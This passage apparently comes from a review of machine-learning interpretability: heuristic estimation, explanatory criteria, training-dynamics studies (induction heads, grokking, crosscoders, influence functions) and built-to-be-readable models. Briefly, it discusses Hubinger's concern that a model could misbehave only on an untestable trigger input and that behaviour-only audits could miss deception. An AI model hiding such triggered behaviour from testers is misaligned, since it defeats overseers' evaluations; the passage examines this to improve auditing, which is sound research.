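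These networks are untrained, however, so the result doesn't yet explain any learned model. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares it to part of the base case in a proof by induction, with training as a much harder inductive step. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) methods for other mathematical problems, which also have no learned parameters. In June 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods for random networks and acknowledged that even tiny trained networks are difficult. That month, one of ARC's researchers conceded that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for permitted algorithms, and does not fully understand any non-trivial example of how to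 find learned structure and use it in an estimate.

### Predicting what a model will do

Developers might instead demonstrate their understanding by predicting a model's behaviour. A regulator could give them unfamiliar prompts and ask for the probabilities of the next word, without letting them run the model. Hubinger considered tests of this kind in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* and found them insufficient, because developers who could use any method could train a similar model and see what it did. For a language model, they could also get good at predicting web text, since that is what the model learned to do. A bank that trained a second network on the same loan records might predict most of the first one's decisions without understanding how either one works.

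The regulator could ban helper models whose behavior the developers can't also predict. But a single multiplication is easy to predict, and enough multiplications chained together reproduce the network, so this rule would still allow a copy of the weights. Asking the developers to predict what happens after an edit to the network would be harder to get around. If the regulator switches off one attention head, a similar model is a poor guide to the result, because its heads probably do different jobs.

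Hubinger's other objection is that even when predictions are honest, success on the tests a regulator can set may not carry over to the situations that matter most. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of a number that nobody can factor, and no tester could produce that input. Hubinger wanted a worst-case guarantee, but as a fallback he suggested requiring developers to explain each failure after it happened. This works only while people can recover from the failures.

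Prediction is therefore better for finding bad explanations than for confirming good ones. If an explanation of the loan model implies that a higher income always helps, and the model refuses someone it would have approved at a lower income, the explanation is wrong, however the developers arrived at it.

### Four conditions and a list of virtues

Two research teams gave explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin *Evaluating Explanations* with this case, then draw on several accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to propose criteria for choosing between explanations.

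An explanation must first meet four conditions to count as valid in mechanistic interpretability:

- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network and not the larger system around it.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist inside the network.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces a continuous chain of steps from cause to result.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

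A decision tree that only imitates the loan model's outputs fails the second condition. A copy of the weights appears to meet all four conditions, so something else has to rule it out.

That is the job of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that the explanation's author had not seen) and being hard to vary. For the last, they score an explanation E by

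hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. A copy of the weights is accurate but does badly on simplicity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four methods. Sorting inputs into clusters gives a falsifiable summary but no causal account. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy, but researchers can keep adding features without much justification, which makes the explanations too easy to adjust. Circuits give causes and testable predictions, but researchers mostly study them one at a time, so the explanations seldom use the same parts to account for several behaviours. There are also few general laws about which circuits to expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, where the tightness of the bound measures accuracy and the length of the proof measures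 simplicity.

These ratings are judgements against a rubric, not measurements. The comparison is uneven because a compact proof tests an explanation that researchers found by some other method, so it can't replace circuits or autoencoders. The virtues can also conflict, as accuracy and simplicity do in the proofs about four numbers, and the framework has no rule for how much of one to give up for the other.

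### Explanations too long for a person to follow

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true. ARC is betting that its approach can succeed without such understanding. In *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because an algorithm, rather than a person, uses it to calculate an estimate. *AlgZoo* therefore describes the approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

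An explanation like this would be enough for some purposes. An examiner might want to know how often the loan model would change its decision if only an applicant's birthplace changed. The answer is a number, and the examiner needs a reason to trust that number more than they need an account of the neurons. But this kind of explanation only answers questions that somebody has thought to ask. It is less help to a developer looking for faults that nobody has anticipated, and no help to a refused applicant.

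An estimate is also harder to trust than a proof. People can rely on a proof that nobody has read if a simple program has checked every step. A heuristic estimate has no equivalent check, because it is accurate only if no important structure has gone unnoticed. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching thoroughly, but nobody could confirm that the search was thorough by reading an explanation they can't follow.

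The structure may not even be visible in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. The Alignment Research Center researcher notes that any analysis that starts from the finished network would fail if the weights were scrambled this way. ARC therefore plans to build its explanations while a model trains, recording each new piece of structure as it appears.

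## Explaining a model by how it was trained

The Alignment Research Center wants to build explanations during training because the finished weights may be unreadable. Other researchers go further and argue that inspecting a finished model, however thoroughly, is not enough to explain it, though they disagree about what is missing.

Lillicrap and Kording explain a network by the recipe for training it: the architecture, loss function and learning rule, which are short enough to understand. They expect the trained weights to be hard to summarise because most of the information in them comes from the world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and nobody could derive these facts from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording therefore count the data as part of the explanation, even though nobody can summarise it. The recipe is also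 more useful than the data, since someone who knows it can train networks for other tasks.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, compares interpretability to evolutionary biology in her 2023 Gradient essay *Interpretability Creationism*. She recalls that Europeans once admired birds for their hospitality to cuckoo chicks. The evolutionary history of cuckoos shows that the birds are being tricked. Similarly, part of a network may look important when it is a side effect or a leftover from early training, like the human tailbone.

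Hubinger makes a more practical argument in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. He defines training process transparency as understanding what happens during training, including when and why a model's features emerge. Without it, developers can't see how a change in training alters the model's internal structure, so they have to get that structure right on the first try, which he doubts people can do.

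### What the final weights settle

One objection is that the final weights fix every output. Two loan models with identical weights but different training histories will treat every applicant identically, and any given change to their activations will have the same effect in both. On this view, history can't be part of how a model works. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, takes a similar view. He told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the core of the field is understanding a single checkpoint. In his series *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, he also writes that networks are confusing enough without a time dimension.

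This reply is correct about one question, but people ask at least three:

- How does the model compute this output?
- Why did training produce a model that computes it this way?
- What would different training have produced?

Biologists make similar distinctions. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts four questions Niko Tinbergen proposed in 1963 for studying animal behaviour, and notes that mechanistic interpretability concentrates on the question about mechanism.

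Lillicrap and Kording's compact principles help with the second and third questions but can't answer the first. The same training code, run on two banks' records, might produce one model that relies on birthplace and one that doesn't. An examiner with only the code couldn't tell which model they were looking at. They would also need the data, and *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) objects that a dataset is not compact. Even with the data, the examiner would have to repeat the training, which would produce the same unexplained weights.

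Saphra's best-known example also involves changing how a model is trained. Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly only to one class, such as cats. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that networks perform better if researchers prevent these neurons from developing, even though one might assume the networks need them. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), by Biderman, Saphra and colleagues, cites later work that explains the neurons as a remnant of early training. The experiment establishes that a network can do well without such neurons, but a network that has them may still use them.

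*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a clearer case of a leftover in small transformers. Early in training, the first layer's attention heads improved the output directly. By the end, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. In 2023, Nanda had expected such "vestigial organs" to exist but knew of no example. Checkpoints explain why the connection is there, but testing the finished network was enough to show that it no longer mattered.

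A model's training history can still help researchers work out how the finished model computes. Because the damage from removing a component can be hard to interpret, Saphra suggests also looking at when the component formed. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear together during training. One group of researchers found that a language model suddenly developed internal structure reflecting syntax and soon afterwards became much better at difficult grammar. According to *Position*, they then changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement. This intervention provides stronger evidence than timing alone.

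Researchers can also use training records to decide where to look in a model. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* used gradients to find important neurons in a language model with 12.2 million parameters. Searching the activations alone didn't reveal these neurons, but setting their weights to zero in the finished model confirmed that they mattered.

Saphra concedes that some claims, such as that a neuron responds to a particular property, can be supported without studying the model's training history, and that causal claims need interventions. She recommends repeating an analysis on several checkpoints, which takes little extra work when the checkpoints are available.

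### How induction heads form

The most studied structure to emerge during training is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises B's score as the next token. It usually depends on a head in an earlier layer that records at each position which token came before.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training to find out whether induction heads explain in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as the tendency of a model's predictions to improve as it reads more of a text, and measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

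In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change caused a visible bump in the loss curve. Some predictions got worse. For example, after reading "Mrs Dursley" twice in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model gave "Mrs Potter" a lower probability than it had before the change.

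One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues tested the connection by changing the architecture so that each token's key vector could include part of the previous token's:

k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. The change gives a single layer the information that an induction head normally gets from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

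The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each and didn't remove any heads from the largest ones. They suggest that the window might be when a model learns to combine its layers, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. This could be part of the explanation for large models, but not for the altered one-layer models, which have no layers to combine.

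*Position* also warns that a constant in-context learning score doesn't mean the mechanism stays the same. It cites later work by Yin and Steinhardt in which language models relied less on induction heads for a task as they memorised the task in their weights. How an ability first formed is therefore an unreliable guide to how the finished model produces it.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a more detailed account of one simplified case. It tracked 19 quantities that describe a small transformer's training. Only three grew large, and together they carried out the steps of an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head still formed, slightly sooner than it had without this restriction.

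### A network that memorised first

The small network that learned modular addition, mentioned at the start of this report, has the best-understood training history of any model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

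The finished network treats numbers as positions on a circle. It converts the inputs a and b to sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 for a whole number k, then combines them to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b). The score for each possible answer c includes

cos(w(a + b − c))

This is largest when c is the correct remainder. For 100 + 50, it is largest at c = 37, because 150 − 37 = 113 and w × 113 is a whole number of turns. Other answers can also score well at one frequency, so the network adds the results for five values of k. Setting any of the five components to zero made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

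Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to measure progress at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss, calculated with only those frequencies left in the output, falls as the circular method improves. Excluded loss, calculated on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed, rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
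|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circular method was therefore developing for about 8,000 epochs before it showed in the accuracy. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. The circular method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it and then removes the memorised answers. The networks didn't learn to generalise without weight decay or a similar technique, and the delay disappeared when there was enough training data.

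Inspecting the final weights would not have revealed that the network memorised first, or that different training would have left it memorising. But the order of the research supports Nanda's view. His team had to understand the finished network before they could interpret its history. He told AXRP that the history then "just fell out". Hubinger likewise expects developers will need to understand individual parts of models before they can understand how training produces them.

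The measures also can't give early warning of the sudden improvement. They depend on five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified in the finished network, so nobody could have calculated them while it was training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't predict when the improvement would come and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task.

### Following features through a language model's training

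Researchers have recently tried to record what a language model learns without first working out each mechanism. Barez and colleagues distinguish two aims of such work: explaining how mechanisms form, and using the changes between checkpoints to learn about the model itself.

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint makes comparison difficult, because each one numbers its features arbitrarily and may learn different ones. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one list of features for several checkpoints at once. If x꜀ is the activation vector at checkpoint c, the crosscoder computes

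f = ReLU(Σ W꜀x꜀ + b), x̂꜀ = D꜀f + d꜀

where the sum runs over the checkpoints. The feature strengths f are common to all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own matrix D꜀ for rebuilding its activations. If a feature doesn't exist yet at some checkpoint, its column in that matrix should be close to zero.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied crosscoders with 16,384 features to the middle layers of three language models, each with about a billion parameters. They tested whether the models made verbs agree with their subjects. On these tests, Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, no better than guessing, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would hurt performance at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. The table lists four of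 Pythia's features.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models first learn features for particular words and word endings, then more abstract ones. The feature for "woman" doesn't fit a steady progression, since it mattered less at the middle checkpoint than before or after. The shares also don't measure the absolute size of an effect. A feature with a tiny effect at every checkpoint could still have a share of 0.99 at the last, so Bayazit and colleagues examined only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

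The crosscoder's design also assumes some of the continuity it is meant to measure. Each feature has a single strength per token, shared across all checkpoints, so the crosscoder can't directly represent a feature that responds to different words at different points in training. This may matter, because *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes features that split and gradually change meaning during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) extends the approach by fitting one list of features to every checkpoint in a pretraining run and tracking how strongly each feature affects next-token scores.

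Circuits change during training too. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2-1B and found that different examples of a task shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens, and fewer as training continued. They couldn't tell how much the circuits mattered along the way, because the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training. *Position* cites work by Tigges and colleagues in which the general mechanism for a task stayed the same across checkpoints while the components that carried it out kept changing. An explanation that names individual heads may therefore become outdated sooner than one that describes the algorithm.

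### Tracing an output to the training data

A developer who finds that a loan model penalises applicants born abroad will want to know which training records caused it. The ideal test would be to delete a record, retrain the model and see what changes. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on training example z when the weights are θ, and suppose that training finds the weights θ̂ with the lowest average loss over n examples. Let m(θ) be the output of interest, such as one applicant's risk score. The estimated change in m from deleting z is

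Δm ≈ (1/n) ∇m(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last term describes how the example's loss changes with the weights. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the data as a whole constrain the weights. The first gradient converts the shift in the weights into a change in the output.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, which it predicts for everyone, and its loss on a value z is ½(θ − z)². Trained on the values 2, 4, 6 and 12, it learns their average, 6. To estimate the effect of deleting 12, we use ∇m = 1, H = 1 and ∇L = 6 − 12 = −6, which give a predicted change of −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, since the average of the other three values is 4. With 10,000 examples, the error would be about 0.01% of the true change.

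Neural networks break the assumptions behind the formula. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, there are many possible minima, and H may have no inverse. For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They can check the formula's estimates by deleting examples, retraining and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones. But two training runs on identical data can differ by chance, so a fair test needs several runs for each deletion. A bank could do this for a small loan model, but few organisations could do it for a large language model.

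*Position* warns that data attribution methods often confuse the average effect of removing an example, over many training runs with shuffled data, with the example's effect on one particular model, given the order of the data in that run. The two can differ because later examples tend to have more influence. A loan record in the last batch might have shifted one applicant's score considerably in the actual run, yet make little difference on average. A developer needs the effect in the actual run to repair the finished model, and the average effect to choose data for the next one.

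Researchers have tested this effect of order in larger models by studying memorisation. The developers of the Pythia models predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Researchers have also tried to forecast which passages a large model will memorise. Partly trained checkpoints of the same model gave better forecasts than smaller, fully trained models, but neither method's forecasts were good enough.

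In a comment on *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger proposes a test of how well developers understand their model. If testers find a failure, the developers would have to fix it by removing training data, without adding any. Adding examples of the right behaviour can fix a failure without anyone knowing its cause, but choosing what to remove requires some idea of what the model learned from each example. Another commenter pointed out that developers of the largest models can't afford to retrain them for this. Hubinger agreed and hoped that someone would find a cheaper approximation.

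Predicting the effect of a broader change to the data is also difficult. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to depict women in each profession in proportion to their actual share of it. *Position* reports that training on data with the same proportions isn't enough, and that no current training method achieves the goal. Developers can predict a language model's loss from its size and computing budget much more reliably. But Biderman, Saphra and colleagues note that someone could make such predictions by fitting a curve to past runs, without understanding what drives the result.

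### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory provides a way to measure change during training without knowing the mechanism. The measure is based on how many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well as the current one. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

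For example, if the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disk of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A model with a lower coefficient is simpler in the sense that its weights can vary more without affecting its performance.

The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* cites work by Lau and colleagues on using the coefficient λ to study sudden changes in training and the emergence of structure. Researchers could use a change in λ to choose which checkpoints to inspect, but they can't identify what formed from a single number for the whole model. The review also reports a hypothesis that new abilities appear when circuits form suddenly. The modular-addition network is a counterexample, since its circuit developed gradually and only the improvement on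 unseen pairs was sudden.

### Who has the checkpoints and the data

Most of this research uses models whose developers published their training records. The Pythia models have 143 evenly spaced checkpoints each and learned from a public dataset in a known order. OLMo's developers also released its data and checkpoints. Stanford researchers released ten GPT-2 models, five in each of two sizes, each with 600 checkpoints and a different random start. Repeated runs like these help researchers distinguish what training reliably produces from what happened once by chance.

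Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, even when they allow some access to a model's internals, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. Outside researchers can therefore study how Pythia learned grammar, but not how a leading chatbot learned to refuse a request.

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger worries that safety standards could make this situation permanent. If outside auditors tested only behaviour, without access to checkpoints or model internals, and models that passed were treated as safe, developers would have little reason to look for deception the tests missed. He would prefer to assess whether developers can explain what sort of model they got and why. An auditor would need at least some of the training records to check such an explanation.

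A bank that trains its own loan model could meet this standard more easily. The model is small enough for the bank to save frequent checkpoints, train it from several random starts and repeat the training without suspect data. If the bank bought the model instead, its contract would have to require the supplier to provide records of the training, because the finished weights don't contain them.

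## Models built to be explainable

A bank that trains its own loan model could choose a kind that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use such models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, rather than try to explain models they can't read.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin first considers explanations that are simpler models, such as a decision tree that imitates the loan network. If the tree computed exactly what the network does, the bank could discard the network and use the tree. So any explanation that is still needed alongside the network must be wrong about it somewhere. If the tree and the network agree on 90% of applicants, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and Rudin concludes that nobody can trust either model.

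The bank could catch these errors by running both models on each applicant. A tree that gives the right output for the wrong reason is harder to catch. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

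Her conclusion also depends on readable models being about as accurate as the ones they replace, so that the bank loses nothing by switching. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong, because it applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A proof that the loan model approves every applicant with a good record and a guarantor is much shorter than the model and contains no errors. She also objects that explanations that make smaller claims often leave out too much. She shows two heatmaps for one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

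### Rules, points and sums

To get a readable model, researchers limit its form and penalise its size. One method searches for the model that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the model gains another rule only if that rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best model is computationally hard in general, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in under a minute for data on reoffending from Broward County, Florida. Its model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. These three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so we can't infer from this comparison how the rules would do against a neural network.

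A scoring system adds whole-number points. In one that Rudin describes, prior arrests and release between the ages of 18 and 24 add points, and release at 40 or older subtracts one. The predicted chance of another arrest within three years is 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)), which is 27% for a score of 0, 50% for 1 and 73% for 2. An algorithm chose the items and points, but a judge can add the points by hand and see which factors the score leaves out.

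An additive model is more flexible. It computes a separate function of each feature and adds the results, so the bank can draw a single plot of how the score changes with income that holds for every applicant. The model has no joint effects to divide among the features, which removes one source of dispute over refusal notices. But if a short credit history and high card use matter only in combination, the model can't represent that effect unless its designers add a term for the pair.

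Rudin also describes rule sets that refuse a loan if any of several conditions holds, such as a short credit history combined with at least one bad past account. Even if the set has hundreds of conditions, the applicant needs to see only one that applies. That condition guarantees the refusal, and no solver is needed to establish this.

The best evidence on accuracy in the bank's case comes from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the black boxes and the readable models, and an additive model she helped build won a prize. In her team's project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and readable results helped the team find and correct errors in the data.

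Rudin expects this elsewhere because many different models often fit a dataset almost equally well, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. This is a conjecture, and it applies best to tables whose columns already mean something, such as income or missed payments. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, where the raw features are pixels. She describes an image classifier that compares parts of a bird with typical parts from its training photographs and is about as accurate as the network it came from. People can follow its final comparison, but the layers that process the image beforehand are still an ordinary neural network.

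A readable loan model could still use address as a proxy for birthplace, but an examiner would at least see that it used the address.

### Concept bottlenecks

Unlike a table with columns such as income, text has no ready-made features, so designers of explainable language models have to create them. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups such designs under five principles, including aligning a model's internal variables with human concepts and making its activity sparse.

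A concept bottleneck network follows the principle of alignment by first estimating a list of named concepts, then predicting the output from those estimates alone. For example, a loan network might estimate how overstretched and how experienced a borrower is, then take a weighted sum of the two. The weighted sum shows how much each concept contributed to the output, but not how the network arrived at its estimates.

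The estimates can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem called leakage. Suppose the network scores applicants 0.71 on "overstretched" if they were born abroad and 0.72 if not. Later computation could use that difference to recover whether an applicant was born abroad. The explanation would correctly report the effect of the "overstretched" variable, but the name would be misleading. One remedy is to train the final step on the true concept labels instead of the network's estimates.

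Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built the largest model of this kind described here. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has about 8 billion parameters and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens. It writes by filling in masked tokens, in blocks of 64. An automated system labelled the original training text with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the output layer, the model splits its internal vector h into three parts:

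h = (named concepts) + (unnamed concepts) + (remainder)

The output layer is linear, so every token's score is exactly the sum of the three contributions. But the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts miss, so the sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. The explanation's value therefore depends on how much the concepts contribute to the scores. During training, Madsen and colleagues sometimes switched off the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it. Removing it altogether harmed performance too much.

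They report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. This figure includes the unnamed concepts and ignores the sign of each contribution. If the named concepts add 3 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 3 and the remainder adds 1, then concepts account for 6/7, or 86%, by this measure, even though they cancel out and the final score equals the remainder.

Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. To isolate the effect of the concepts on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without them over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the concepts reduce performance only slightly and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. For the full-size model, this conclusion is an extrapolation, because that model was compared with other developers'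 models, which differ in many ways besides the concepts.

If a model uses its concepts, its output should change when someone changes them. After the main training run, adding a concept's direction to Steerling's activations made the concept appear more strongly in its text than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2). But the writing was worse, scoring 0.97 against 1.59 for prompting, and about a third of the less common concepts never activated at any strength. The developers then added practice with this kind of steering to a later stage of training. They don't claim that the whole model is understandable, and the layers that produce h are as hard to interpret as those of any other transformer.

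### Transformers with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make those layers readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

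The models were tested on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when every node outside it was fixed at its average value. A node is a single neuron or channel, much smaller than an attention head. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss on the training data.

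The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the answer.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a good score for the circuit, because the prediction concerned inputs outside the original task.

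They also confirmed that removing the circuits badly damaged performance, but the circuits did not fully pass the stricter test of causal scrubbing. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, partly because current chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the Alignment Forum post about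 the paper, asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of these models' nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

### Small circuits that mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit for the nonsensical task of continuing a sentence about a woman with "when" and one about a man with "is". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she". Some nodes also carried different information in the circuit than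 in the full model.

A further test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori's search for circuits used only sentences naming one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the opposite rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that used the opposite rule and failed on same-gender sentences.

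Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. The search keeps nodes that give the right answer when the rest are removed, so it can assemble a mechanism that the model never used. Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. The results therefore don't refute the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted the full model's mistakes, but they show that a small, readable circuit needs to be tested on predictions like these.

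Sparse activity doesn't remove back-up mechanisms either. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time. Another language model wrote descriptions of sampled neurons and used them to predict when the neurons would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model.

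For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the next word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. The median size was 12. The table shows four of the circuits.

| Next word | Neurons in circuit | Probability kept by the circuit alone | Probability left after removing the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "table" | 19 | 96% | 1% |
| "eat" | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| "treasure" | 12 | 95% | 61% |
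| "mirror" | 3 | 96% | 91% |

In four of the 15 cases, more than half of the probability remained after the removal. The three neurons for "mirror" are a nearly perfect circuit by the usual measure of faithfulness, but the model hardly depends on them.

### From readable models to ordinary ones

A bank can replace its loan network with an additive model, but nobody can yet replace a leading chatbot with a weight-sparse model, so researchers want to use sparse models to learn about dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation-mark type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark rather than a double one. A similar change for choosing between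 a colon and a new line had a weaker effect. These experiments locate signals that control the dense model's output, but the dense model may compute those signals differently from the sparse one. To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusing requests.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers. Each sparse neuron's signal ended up mostly in about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mixed signals from about 150 sparse ones. The theory of superposition predicts this pattern, although an ordinary model doesn't learn by copying a sparse one.

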